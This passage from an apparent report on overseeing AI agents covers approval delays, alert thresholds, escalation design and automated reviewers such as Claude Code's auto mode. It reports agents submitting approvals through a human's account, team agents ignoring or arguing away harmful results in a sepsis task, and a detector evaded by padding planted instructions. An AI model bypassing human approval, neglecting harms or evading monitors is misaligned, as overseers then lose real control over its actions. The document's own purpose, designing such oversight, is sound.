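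The cost of a check makes no difference to the schedule, which is a gap in the method. Azevedo minimises the total cost of intervention, but each step has a minimum frequency, so the cheapest solution is always to use that minimum. An expensive check and a cheap one get the same interval if their steps decline at the same rate. The autonomy time is also an average, and in his model quality would fall too low before then in more than half of runs, so a cautious company would intervene sooner.

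The schedule also assumes that each output is simply right or wrong, that steps fail independently, and that reviewers always catch the same share of errors. The experiments on human reviewers give good reason to doubt the last assumption. Azevedo tested the theory mainly on simulations that make the same assumptions, and even there it overestimated autonomy times by about 20%.

His advice to record how good the work was before anyone corrected it depends less on the formula. In the software example, the reviewing step got 62% of its outputs right on its own and 90% after correction. A manager who saw only the 90% figure would give the step too much freedom.

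### What have companies measured?

Slower approvals don't necessarily reduce output, because a team with many changes under way can finish more each week even while each one takes longer. When Manji's startup made approval by a second person binding, the median time from opening a pull request to merging it rose from 1.0 to 21.7 hours, but merges also rose from 45 to 129 a week. At the same time, the team began merging pull requests one at a time, split up its automatic tests and cleared a large backlog, so Manji doesn't attribute either increase to the approval rule.

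A company measuring the cost of human review shouldn't assume that every approval took a person's attention. Of the 263 merges made while the approval rule was fully enforced, 71 rested only on an approval that an agent had submitted through Manji's account. The records can't show whether he or the agent made the decision, so the rule didn't guarantee that a second person had considered those changes.

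Data from software analytics vendors suggest that agents' work waits a long time for review. LinearB's *ai in software development* puts the wait before a reviewer picks up a pull request at 17.6 hours for agents' work and 3.4 hours for work done without AI. Osmani's *Agentic Code Review* cites Faros AI data on 22,000 developers, in which the median review time rose more than fivefold as teams went from low to high AI use.

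In public projects, by contrast, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) found in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* that agents' pull requests are merged several times faster than people's. This may be because 40% of them are examined only by the developer who ran the agent, compared with 22% of human pull requests. That developer already knows what they asked for and can approve it at once, whereas a colleague has to find the time. Agarwal and colleagues also warn that such results can reverse depending on how researchers count. For instance, whether agents' work gets more or less independent review than people's depends on whether the developer who ran the agent counts as a reviewer.

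Some of the delay is useful. In *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026), reviewers took longer to review agents' pull requests that affected security and wrote more than twice as many comments on them.

Anthropic reports the most direct figure on lost output. Its Team and Enterprise customers who use Claude Code's auto mode, in which a classifier checks commands instead of the user, produce about 25% more pull requests. Fewer approval stops could have this effect. In *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro describes an agent that ran from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and produced three pull requests. The agent might have stopped at its first question if it had needed manual approval.

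But people chose whether to adopt auto mode, and those who did may already have been heavier users. If they already produced ten pull requests a week and everyone else produced eight, the gap would be 25% even if auto mode had no effect. Anthropic doesn't describe any adjustment for this. A company could get a much better estimate by randomly assigning developers to manual or automatic approval for a month.

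More pull requests don't necessarily mean more useful work, either. Herbold (2026), in *What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?*, simulated software teams in 432 scenarios, counting developers' pay, the price of running agents and the damage from bugs that reach customers. Supervising agents took up developers' time, but escaped bugs were the largest cost. The cheapest teams spent 61% of their agent budget on finding bugs. The results depend on Herbold's estimates of what bugs cost, but they suggest that a company shouldn't remove checks just because it can measure the hours they take.

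### A trading agent with and without approval

*AllPath* (Zhang, 2026) tested the same personal trading agent first with human approval and then without it. The agent, also called AllPath, manages a practice account with live market prices but no real money. Each night it reviews its day and proposes changes to its own trading rules.

For the first two and a half weeks, Zhang had to approve each of the six changes that came out of these nightly reviews. He took a median of 8.8 hours to decide, ranging from 11 minutes to 80.7 hours over a weekend. For the next five weeks, changes took effect without him if they passed automatic checks, which among other things prevented the agent from giving itself more authority. All 56 changes passed, each within about two minutes.

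The overnight waits probably cost the account little, because the agent proposed its changes after the market closed. Zhang considers a decision the next morning acceptable for changes of this kind. The slowest decision took 80.7 hours, and a wait that long starting after the close includes at least one full day of trading. Zhang doesn't report the account's returns, so the cost of that delay can't be calculated.

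Zhang used the approval step to reject two of the six proposals, both to buy more shares after a price rise. They had passed all the automatic checks, but he believed the rally in semiconductor shares was temporary.

After Zhang stopped approving changes in advance, he still reviewed them later. The agent added 19 rules on its own during the autonomous period, and he removed 11 of them, after a median of eight days. In the largest case, the agent added the same exit rule to four strategies on August 31, and he removed it from all four on September 8. He points out that a removal doesn't prove the rule was bad. Still, he seems to have replaced a wait of hours before each change with a risk that unwanted changes would stay in place for a week. He doesn't report how long he spent on reviews in either period, so the autonomous weeks may not have saved him any work.

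AllPath also had a circuit breaker, an automatic rule that restricts a system when a measured quantity passes a limit. If the account's value fell too far below its peak, new changes would need approval again until Zhang reset the breaker. It never tripped, so the experiment doesn't show whether it would have worked. The breaker also responds only to losses. During the autonomous period, the broker's system once replied to orders with a success message but no order number, so AllPath recorded trades that never happened and used up five rules that could fire only once. Zhang found the problem by reading the trading journal.

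The two periods aren't a controlled comparison, because the market changed between them and the only reviewer was also the paper's lead author. A reviewer with real money at stake might answer faster or reject more.

### Ways to shorten the wait

With asynchronous approval, the agent sends its request to wherever the reviewer will see it and continues with other work, so often neither has to wait. Before auto mode existed, the Nuro engineer in Vorwerck's article built a tool that allowed routine actions and sent sensitive ones to Slack, a workplace chat service, for a person to decide.

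The reviewer can also give conditional approval in advance. At six in the evening, the billing engineer could approve the migration provided the rehearsal has no more than 20 failed records and the number of affected customers matches the plan. The harness has to test those conditions itself. At Manji's startup, an engineer approved two pull requests "with one precondition", which he wrote in a comment. GitHub recorded these as ordinary approvals, and both changes were merged without the fix he had asked for.

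Late approvals also need care because the reviewer may be looking at old information. GitHub can tie an approval to an exact version of the code but, according to *Guarded Commits*, not to a fixed copy of the evidence the reviewer saw. If the engineer's approval depends on the rehearsal report, the harness should save that report with the approval and request a new approval if the result changes.

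Simple reminders may help more than any of this. *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests* (2026) cites a randomised trial at Microsoft in which a tool called Nudge reminded people about overdue pull requests and cut the time to resolve them by 60%. That trial dealt with ordinary software teams, and a reminder sent overnight won't help much unless someone is paid to respond to it then.

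While they wait, agents can do any work that doesn't depend on the answer. They can also start on a plan before it's approved. Suppose the billing plan waits seven hours for review and the coding agents start on it immediately. If the engineer is as likely to reject it as Claude Code's users are to reject a plan (39%), the agents will on average waste up to 2.7 hours of work and save 4.3 hours of delay. That's a good trade when computing is cheap and the agents are working on a separate copy, but it would be a very bad way to run the migration. The engineer may also be reluctant to reject a plan that the agents have already built.

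People can work in parallel too. The Nuro engineer usually has three or four sessions open and checks each one when he needs to. This keeps him busy while any one agent is working, but each extra session adds requests to his queue.

Reviewing requests in batches helps when interruptions take up a lot of the reviewer's time. Suppose an engineer gets 20 requests in an eight-hour day, each takes six minutes to review, and she needs another four minutes to get back to her own work after each interruption. Answering them one by one takes 200 minutes. If she reviews five at a time every two hours, she needs only 136 minutes, but the average request waits more than an hour. That delay would be acceptable for changes to the help pages, but not when a waiting agent is holding up the release. She should still decide on each request separately, because a single button that approves all five would make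 it easy to miss a bad one.

If reviewers still get too many requests, the company has to limit the requests or add reviewers. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum load for each reviewer and tracking how long requests have been waiting. Above that maximum, the company should slow the system down, pause low-priority agents or bring in more people. With six-minute reviews, a limit of eight requests an hour would keep the average wait to 24 minutes during the working day.

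Sampling saves the most time, because people check only some of the work and the rest goes ahead. It works well for widespread mistakes but often misses rare ones. If the new billing software has 40,000 customers and gets the invoices wrong for all 8,000 annual ones, a random sample of 20 invoices has a 99% chance of including at least one wrong invoice. If a fault affects only 40 customers, the chance falls to 2%.

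The largest AI companies already rely on very small samples to review their own agents. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), automatic monitors at Anthropic flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and people read about 50 of them. If those 50 were chosen at random, a problem present in one in a thousand flagged transcripts would have about a 5% chance of turning up in a given week. The real chance may be much higher because AI systems often make a first pass over the flagged cases, but it then depends on how well those systems choose which transcripts people read.

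## When should a warning from monitoring stop the work and call a person?

The operator has to decide beforehand which warnings interrupt a running pipeline and which justify waking someone. Reading a sample of flagged transcripts helps a company learn from its agents' past work, but it can't stop an action in progress. If too few warnings trigger an interruption or a call, harm continues while the evidence sits in a log, and if too many do, the pipeline barely moves and people stop reading the alerts.

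### Ninety-seven emails at Knight Capital

The trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in August 2012, after nobody acted on an hour and a half of warning emails. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US stock-market regulator, describes what happened. Knight had installed new code on its order router, the program that splits customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. Old code on that server no longer kept count of the shares it had traded, so it didn't stop when an order was complete.

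Between about 8:01 a.m. and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system sent a group of staff 97 emails about an error in the router. Knight hadn't designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

Once the market opened, the router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. Senior staff saw a large position building in an internal account. But their monitoring screen didn't show the account's limit or send automatic alerts, and its figures lagged when trading was heavy. The limit was $2 million, and Knight hadn't connected it to anything that could stop orders. The firm was left with about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions. If these had built up evenly, the account would have passed its limit in less than a second.

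Staff looked for the fault while the router kept trading, and the firm lost about $10 million a minute on average. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, and those servers began sending bad orders too. The SEC concluded that Knight's technology staff had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

An alert to a named engineer at 8:01 might well have been enough, because a person still had time to act before the market opened. After it opened, only an automatic stop could have kept the loss small. As an example of a missing control, the SEC cites a comparison of the orders leaving the router with those entering it. The billing company could similarly compare the customers its new software charges with those whose paid period has ended according to the old billing records.

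### What each signal catches

An AI pipeline can produce many kinds of warning, and each one misses some kinds of harm:

| Signal | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated refusals of an agent's requests | An agent trying to get round a limit, or a permission that somebody set wrongly | Harm that needs no forbidden step |
| Budget overrun | Loops, and tasks that have grown far beyond the plan | Cheap damage, such as deleting a table |
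| Access outside the task's scope | A misread task, or an agent following instructions that an attacker planted | Misuse of access that the agent is supposed to have |
| Unusual rate of calls | Runaway repetition, as at Knight | Mistakes at a normal pace |
| Failed tests | Code that doesn't do what the tests expect | Errors that the tests share with the plan |
| The agent's own doubt | Ambiguous instructions that no outside measurement would show | Confident mistakes |

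The misread billing plan sets off no warning until 2:10 a.m., because the agents stay within their permissions and budget, the tests pass, and the planning agent reports no uncertainty. A comparison with the old billing records could have caught the mistake before the first charge.

Minor events can also add up to a warning. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a paper on robots, lists repeated replanning, unusually long tasks and frequent safety-filter activations as signs of shrinking safety margins, even if no single event is a failure. Similarly, an agent that has rewritten its migration program six times may deserve a review before it works on customer records, even if the sixth version passes its tests.

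An agent's self-reports are probably the weakest signal to rely on alone. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) suggests that outside measurements, such as changes in how often an agent calls its tools, could be more reliable, though it leaves open which best predict failure.

### Will the agents raise the alarm themselves?

A team of agents may overlook a problem that a single agent would have dealt with. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of one project manager and eight coders, all running on the same model. In one task, they had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient. No program could meet both requirements, so the agents had to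 choose between them.

With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the sepsis detection rate was 59 percentage points lower for the team's programs than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points with two other models, and five points or less with the remaining two. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at three points. A company therefore can't predict how a team will behave by testing one agent, or by testing the team on a different task.

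Another model read the transcripts of the sepsis runs. It found that teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, to notice that it was missing patients, and to try to fix the problem once they noticed it. Some agents left the problem to a colleague or argued that it didn't need fixing. Together, testing, noticing and fixing accounted for 84% of the average gap. Srinivasan and colleagues observed these behaviours without controlling them, so that figure doesn't prove that the behaviours caused the gap.

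One version of the team required coders to escalate any safety concern to the project manager. Neither this rule nor having agents review each other's work reliably closed the gap. A likely reason is that an escalation rule has no effect until someone notices a problem, and in ordinary teams an agent noticed harmful results in only about 27% of runs.

Naming a safety lead worked better. The manager made one coder responsible for the whole system's safety and let it change any file. On average, this raised the share of sepsis cases caught by 26 percentage points over an ordinary team, about as much as using a single agent did. But the gain was 79 points with Mythos Preview and zero with Claude Opus 4.1. Adding a written safety specification raised the average gain to 32 points and made the gain more reliable. On the news task, the lead alone made little difference, but the lead and specification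 together closed about two-thirds of the gap.

The study used only Claude models. A program can also catch more sepsis by treating more patients, so a higher score doesn't make it better overall. But the billing company could adopt the idea with little effort by making one agent responsible for running the complete billing system on a copy of real records and letting that agent block the release. The company would still need monitoring outside the team, because the safety lead could misread the plan too.

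### From a log entry to a halt

Not every warning has to stop the work. An operator can choose from a ladder of responses:

| Response | What happens | When the billing company might use it |
|---|---|---|
| Log | The harness records the event for later | An agent asks for one file it has no right to read |
| Notify | A person gets a message and the work continues | The run has used 80% of its budget |
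| Restrict | The agent loses some of its powers and continues with the rest | The coding agent repeatedly tries to reach an unapproved website |
| Pause | The work stops with its state saved | More than 20 records fail to convert |
| Halt | The agents' programs end and their credentials stop working | An agent uses a password that nobody gave it |

Restricting an agent is useful when a warning is worrying but probably false. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, recommends suspending the tools that act on the outside world and letting the agent continue in simulation. The operator can also revoke short-lived credentials and limit outgoing connections, while keeping the session's state for investigators. If the warning is false, the company loses much less than if it had halted the run.

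How far to escalate a warning depends on how severe the harm could be, how much time is left, and whether anyone can undo the action. *Think Before You Act* (2026) proposes sending an action to a person if a rule forbids it outright, if nobody can undo it, or if the agent is unsure whether the rules allow it. Otherwise, the agent would correct its own plan.

What the agent is allowed to do matters too. In *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, a survey of agents that run computer networks and cloud services, Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026) propose setting spending limits, independent checks and rollback requirements according to how much authority an agent has. They found fairly strong evidence for agents that only read data and diagnose faults, but much less for agents that change live systems. That is a reason to give the migration agent stricter limits than the planning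 agent.

If the harm will become permanent before a person can respond, the harness should pause the work before calling someone. On the billing night, half of the 2,000 charges went out after the alert. An automatic pause at 2:10 would have prevented those charges, and the engineer could then have safely spent an hour on the diagnosis.

The UK Health and Safety Executive's *Why is alarm management an issue?* similarly advises industrial plants to set alarm levels that give operators time to carry out a defined response before conditions get worse. At Knight, no alarm level would have left people enough time once trading had begun.

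An operator can also respond more strongly if a problem continues. *Assured autonomy* (2025) recommends narrowing what the system may do when it first crosses a threshold, switching to a cautious fallback if the breach persists, and requiring human authorisation if the risk stays high. The billing company could block an agent's first forbidden request, take away the tool after the third, and pause the agent if it then tries another route.

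For each condition it monitors, a company should write down the assumption behind it, the signal and how often it updates, the threshold, the response and its deadline, and who is responsible. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence*, the source of this list, also recommends deciding what happens if the monitor fails. For example, charging could pause if the billing monitor receives no data for five minutes, until the data returns.

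### Why most alerts are false alarms

Suppose a company's agents take 10,000 actions, ten of them harmful. Its monitor catches 90% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions | 9 | 1 |
| Harmless actions | about 100 | about 9,890 |

The monitor raises about 109 alerts and only nine are real, or 8%. The false alarm rate looks low, but it applies to almost a thousand times as many actions as the catch rate does. In general,

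```
share of alerts that are real = π × R / (π × R + (1 − π) × F)
```

where *π* is the share of actions that are harmful, *R* is the share of harmful actions that the monitor catches, and *F* is its false alarm rate. If the monitor caught all ten harmful actions, the share of real alerts would rise only from 8% to 9%. But if the false alarm rate fell to 0.1%, there would be about 19 alerts and 47% would be real.

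Published tests can hide how many of a detector's alerts would be false in practice, because the tests contain so many attacks. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) examined eleven evaluations in which attacks or other anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test cases. They calculated how detectors would perform if attackers hijacked only 2% of sessions. At that rate, one simple detector would raise about 12 false alerts for every real one.

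They also tested AlignmentCheck, a monitor released by Meta that uses a language model to check whether an agent is pursuing a goal its user didn't set. With an open model, it flagged 90% of hijacked sessions and 17% of harmless ones. If 2% of sessions were hijacked, about 10% of its alerts would be real. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, it flagged 88% of hijacked sessions and 4% of harmless ones, so about 32% of its alerts would be real at the same hijacking rate.

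*Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) found that between 39% and 58% of the alarms from mainstream agent monitors were false. The share would probably be higher in ordinary use if unsafe runs were rarer there than in the study.

An alert can be worth sending even when most of the monitor's alerts are false. The rule for approval gates applies, with the share of real alerts replacing the chance of a serious error. Suppose a phone call at two in the morning takes up two hours of the engineer's time, including the slow start next day, and the engineer responds correctly to half of the real alerts. If a correct response saves 200 hours, the call is worthwhile when more than 2% of alerts are real. If it saves only 20 hours, more than 20% have to be real. The monitor with 8% real alerts should therefore wake the engineer for a threat to the customer database,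 but not for a broken help page.

Automatic pauses need a very low false alarm rate, because one false alarm can hold up the whole run. In a run of 1,000 harmless actions, a monitor with a 1% false alarm rate would pause the work about ten times. If the errors are independent, only 37% of harmless runs would finish without a false pause at a 0.1% rate, compared with 90% at 0.01%. If each false pause lasted until morning, even the 0.1% monitor would delay most overnight runs. A company should reserve automatic pauses for exact measurements, such as the number of charges sent, and respond to vaguer suspicions by restricting a single tool.

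### Getting to fewer false alarms

The simplest way to reduce false alarms is to raise the alert threshold, but the monitor will then miss more failures. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) recommends setting the threshold according to how many alerts a team can handle. In its tests, at least 97% of flags were correct, but 87% of the runs had failed. If only one run in a hundred failed, just 9% of flags would be correct at the paper's 10% false alarm rate, even if the detector caught every failure.

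A threshold can also go out of date. When Abbasi and colleagues hid the names of all the tools that one detector knew, its false alarm rate rose from 19% to 66%. A company that gives its agents new tools should measure the rate again. Monitors that rarely raise alarms need checking too, because they may be missing attacks. In another test, the same detector's catch rate fell from 77% to 3% when 1,200 characters of padding were added to the text containing the attackers' hidden instructions.

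Grouping alerts helps when many have the same cause. If a web service goes down and an agent retries 60 times, the engineer needs one message with a count of 60. Knight's 97 emails might have been harder to ignore as a single alert that began at 8:01 and showed a rising count. But if the billing company grouped all alerts from one agent, 59 harmless retries could hide a payment to the wrong account. It is safer to group only alerts with the same action, target and error, and to send a new alert if any of these changes.

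A second automated check can remove more false alarms before they reach a person. In the earlier example, the first monitor flags 109 of 10,000 actions. If a slower, more expensive check then keeps 90% of the real alerts and 10% of the false ones, about 18 alerts reach a person, and 45% of them are real. The two stages together catch 81% of harmful actions, compared with 90% for the first monitor alone, and the company runs the slower check 109 times instead of 10,000.

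That calculation assumes independent mistakes, which is as doubtful for monitors as for human reviewers. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* points out that monitors built from AI agents can share the weaknesses of the agents they watch. Different evidence, such as the payment processor's own records, would help here too.

*Parallax* includes a small test of this approach. When a classifier checked every type of action, the system blocked 18 of 50 legitimate actions. Most of those errors came from a classifier trained on malicious text, which misclassified ordinary file changes, emails and web requests. The system blocked none of the 50 when it sent the types of action that were often misclassified straight to a slower check that used context. With so few actions, the actual false alarm rate could still be around 6%, and a test with only legitimate actions can't show whether the change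 let more harmful ones through.

### How many alarms can one person handle?

Process industries such as oil refining have studied this question for decades. The IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) summarises the main industrial standards. It gives a target of about one alarm every ten minutes per operator console in normal operation, because an operator needs roughly that long to assess a problem, correct it and see the plant respond. More than ten alarms in ten minutes counts as a flood, which should happen less than 1% of the time.

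Many plants have had far more alarms than these targets allow. The Energy Institute's *Alarm handling* (2011) compares a recommended 144 alarms a day with averages of 1,200 in oil and gas, 1,500 in petrochemicals and 2,000 in power generation. Power plants had peaks of 350 alarms in ten minutes. According to HSE, staff at the Milford Haven refinery in Wales faced a barrage of alarms for five hours before the 1994 explosion. *Avoiding the high risk of alarm floods*, from the industrial equipment users' association EEMUA, warns that alarms in bad conditions can be numerous enough to overload the operator and cause failures.

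If the billing agents took 10,000 actions over ten hours, the monitor with a 1% false alarm rate would send an alert every five and a half minutes, about twice the industrial target. At 0.1%, it would send one about every half hour. But those targets are for operators on duty at a console, and the IChemE Safety Centre says other kinds of workplace should adjust them. An engineer asleep at home needs a far lower limit. To wake the engineer needlessly at most once a week, the company would need a false alarm rate of about one in 70,000 actions. Only a few exact rules are likely to achieve that, so most warnings should wait in a list for the morning.

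The IChemE Safety Centre also suggests giving about 80% of alarms low priority, 15% medium and 5% high. If a third of all alarms have high priority, either the plant is very dangerous or somebody has set the priorities badly. It suggests that a plant with too many alarms start with the "bad actors", the few that repeat often and unnecessarily. The billing company could likewise check every Monday which rules triggered the most alerts, then either fix what caused those alerts or change the rules.

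### What the person should receive

A good escalation gives one named person enough information to make one decision. At 2:10 a.m., the engineer might receive this:

```
TO         Engineer on call until 02:25, then the deputy
STATUS     Charging paused at 02:10, after 1,000 charges
TRIGGER    Limit for charges at night: 100
EVIDENCE   All 20 customers sampled had already paid for the year
           (source: old billing records)
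UNKNOWN    How many charges the processor can still cancel
CHOICES    1. Keep charging off and cancel what we can
           2. Keep charging off and decide in the morning
           3. Send 10 more charges, then pause again
DEADLINE   02:40, because cancelling takes 20 minutes
           and becomes impossible from 03:00
NO ANSWER  Charging stays off
```

The name matters because people in a group, like the one that received Knight's emails, may each assume that somebody else is dealing with the problem. The status comes next because someone who has just woken up needs to know whether the harm is continuing.

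AWS's *Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* recommends showing the reviewer the proposed action, the agent's reasoning, an assessment of the impact and the history of the run. *Think Before You Act* asks for the action, the rule that triggered the escalation and the agent's reasoning about it. The agent's reasoning can help, but it could also persuade a tired engineer to accept the agent's mistake. It should therefore come after evidence from independent records, or behind a link.

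The company can set the engineer's deadline by working backwards from when charges can no longer be cancelled. In this example, the first charges went out at 2:00, the processor can cancel a charge up to an hour after it goes out, and cancelling takes 20 minutes, so somebody has to decide by 2:40. If the engineer has until 2:25 to answer, the deputy has 15 minutes left to decide. If the deputy needs those 15 minutes to reach a laptop, that isn't enough, and the company should alert both at once, with the engineer in charge if both answer.

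The software has to enforce the engineer's choices. Jarmak (2026) warns in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* that a review can record a rejection without blocking the action. If the engineer chooses to keep charging disabled, the harness should block every route to the payment processor until somebody changes that decision.

### If nobody answers

A stopped system can wait until a person responds or continue after a deadline. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) defines an escalation as suspending the agent's work until somebody with more authority answers. AWS recommends passing an unanswered request to a second reviewer or falling back to a safe default, so that the agent doesn't wait forever.

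Whether the agent should stop or continue by default depends on the loss from waiting and the harm that continuing might do. Suppose an alert has an 8% chance of being real, and ignoring a real one would lose 200 hours of work. Continuing would lose 16 hours on average. The billing company treats a six-hour wait as equivalent to losing about 42 minutes of engineer time, so the agent should stay stopped. If the worst outcome were a badly worded help page that took two hours to fix, continuing would lose only about ten minutes on average, and the agent should carry on.

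Continuing before the deadline is harder to justify, because the person asked for approval may reject an action the agent has already taken.

Stopping can also do harm. If the billing company pauses the agents that answer customers, people with urgent problems get no reply. A safe default might be to keep answering simple questions, suspend refunds and tell customers when a person will be available. For the billing update, the company can go back to the old software, which still works as long as the customer records are in the old format.

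A circuit breaker that pauses the work can reset itself after a fixed time and let the work resume. This works well when the cause is temporary, such as an overloaded web service, but waiting ten minutes won't correct a misreading of a billing plan. A breaker that allowed 100 charges and reset every ten minutes would let through about 3,500 more by eight in the morning. The company should use a breaker that only a person can reset, like the one on AllPath's trading account, and keep the reset control where the agents can't reach it.

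The person resetting the breaker should have to record what caused the trip and what has changed since. They can then restart with ten charges and compare them with the old billing records before allowing more. If the breaker keeps tripping on nights when nothing is wrong, the engineer will probably start resetting it without looking. The company should correct the limit before that happens.

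## Can an automated reviewer take over part of the human's job?

Another model can judge many of an agent's requests before they reach a person. Claude Code's auto mode does this in place of most permission prompts, and OpenAI's Codex has a similar option called Auto-review. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive Claude Code sessions now start in auto mode on every subscription plan. These reviewers can take over most approvals of single actions. But they judge whether an action is allowed, and an allowed action can still rest on a bad plan.

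### How the reviewer works

Claude Code checks each action in a fixed order, set out in Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*:

1. If somebody has written a rule for the action, Claude Code follows it. The rule can allow the action, forbid it or require a person's approval.
2. Without such a rule, the agent can read files and edit those in its project folder, apart from some protected settings.
3. A separate model, the classifier, judges nearly everything else, including most shell commands and network requests.
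4. If the classifier refuses, the agent has to look for a safer way to do the job.

A written ban therefore holds whatever the classifier would have decided. But in auto mode, Claude Code suspends very broad permissions, such as permission to run any Python program, because some of the riskiest commands would otherwise never reach the classifier.

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, explains that an agent could otherwise talk the classifier into a bad decision. The drawback is that when an agent tries to cancel job 123, the classifier can't check whether the agent looked the number up or made it up.

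In Codex, a second agent answers the main agent's requests to act outside the sandbox. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, this reviewer sees tool outputs and the main agent's visible messages, but not its private reasoning, and can look things up. It has more evidence than Anthropic's classifier, but also more text that could mislead it.

After a refusal, Claude Code and Codex both tell the agent not to try to get the same result another way. If Claude Code's classifier refuses three actions in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking a person, and auto mode resumes once the person approves an action. Codex interrupts the agent after three refusals in a row, or 10 in the last 50 reviews.

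Anthropic has reported that the classifier blocks 0.4% of harmless actions. At that rate, an agent doing nothing wrong would be blocked about twenty times in 5,000 actions, but almost never three times in a row by chance. Three blocks in a row therefore suggest a common cause, which Anthropic says is usually that the classifier lacks information about the company's systems.

The fallback works only if somebody is there to answer. In March, Claude Code ended a run that had no way to ask a person. According to the newer documentation, the refused action doesn't run but the agent keeps working. If the billing company wants repeated refusals to stop an overnight run, it may have to write that rule itself.

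### Six hours or ninety seconds

Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, describe what happened to 10,000 actions by agents at OpenAI:

| Outcome | Actions |
|---|---|
| Ran inside the sandbox without review | 9,280 |
| Reviewer approved | 713 |
| Reviewer refused, and the agent found a safer way | 4 |
| Reviewer refused, and the agent stopped to ask the user | 3 |

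Without the reviewer, people would have received 720 requests instead of three. At 30 seconds each, that's six hours of work instead of 90 seconds, not counting the time agents spend waiting. The 30 seconds is an assumption, but volunteers in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues took 16 to 39 seconds.

The sandbox saves more time than the reviewer. A person would need 83 hours to approve all 10,000 actions. The sandbox removes 77 of those hours, and the reviewer then removes most of the other six. OpenAI therefore advises companies with too many routine requests to adjust the sandbox first.

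OpenAI calls the snapshot illustrative and says the ratios depend on the work and the sandbox. The snapshot also counts only interruptions, so we can't tell how many of the 713 approvals were mistakes. Such mistakes could matter more than the time saved. If the reviewer let through one extra mistake that wasted 200 hours in every 33 batches of this size, it would cancel out the saving in review time.

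### How accurate are these reviewers?

The developers' published figures come from very different tests:

| Developer | Tested on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Synthetic cases of agents going beyond what the user wanted | Refused 90.3% |
| OpenAI | Real requests from agents used inside the company | Approved 99.1% |
| Anthropic | 10,000 real actions by agents its staff were using | Blocked 0.4% of harmless actions |
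| Anthropic | 52 real actions that went too far | Missed 17% |
| Anthropic | 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | Missed 5.7% |
| Anthropic, with Apollo Research | Synthetic attacks | Missed 7%, down from 12% before improvements |

OpenAI's reviewer caught 90.3% of the synthetic cases, which covered unintended data transfers, weakened security and irreversible actions, so it missed almost one in ten. The 99.1% approval rate measures convenience and is weak evidence of accuracy, since a reviewer that approved everything would score 100%.

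Anthropic's 17% miss rate is more useful because it comes from real mistakes, but it is based on only about nine misses out of 52 actions, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The test also leaves out mistakes that nobody noticed, because the 52 actions came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or somebody flagged it later.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as approved by the user. At the billing company, the engineer might approve a migration of test customers, and the classifier might treat that as permission to migrate the real ones.

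Anthropic could catch more dangerous actions by accepting more false alarms. Its classifier runs a quick check that leans towards blocking, then a slower one that reconsiders whatever the first flagged. The quick check alone missed 6.6% of the 52 dangerous actions and blocked 8.5% of harmless ones. Adding the slower check prevents about 810 false alarms in every 10,000 harmless actions but raises the miss rate to 17%.

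A false alarm does less damage when it blocks an agent's action than when it wakes an engineer. Suppose again that ten of 10,000 actions are harmful. At Anthropic's March rates, the classifier would refuse about eight harmful actions and 40 harmless ones, so only one refusal in six would be justified. That is too few to justify phoning someone at night, but an agent can usually find another way to continue after a needless refusal.

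### Do sessions with an automated reviewer do less harm?

In Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers, the classifier caught far more planted commands than people did. Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model then rated how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm meant harm at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database.

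Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested. In auto mode the share was 2.4%, and it was lower than with manual approval at every severity level Anthropic tested.

This is encouraging because it comes from ordinary use, but it doesn't prove that auto mode caused the difference. Developers chose their own mode, and some may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work, as Anthropic advises.

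Looking only at flagged sessions can also make one mode seem safer than the other when they are equally safe. Suppose 10,000 manual sessions and 10,000 auto-mode sessions each include six harmful ones, and the safety systems flag all twelve. If they flag 100 manual sessions in total but 250 auto-mode sessions, the harmful share of flagged sessions is 6% in manual mode and 2.4% in auto mode. Anthropic doesn't say how many sessions it flagged in each mode, so readers can't check whether something like this happened.

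The model that rated the sessions could misjudge consent the same way the classifier does. It would then miss some of the harm the classifier let through, and auto mode would look safer than it is. Having people rate a random sample of the sessions would help settle this.

### Why one test found an 81% miss rate

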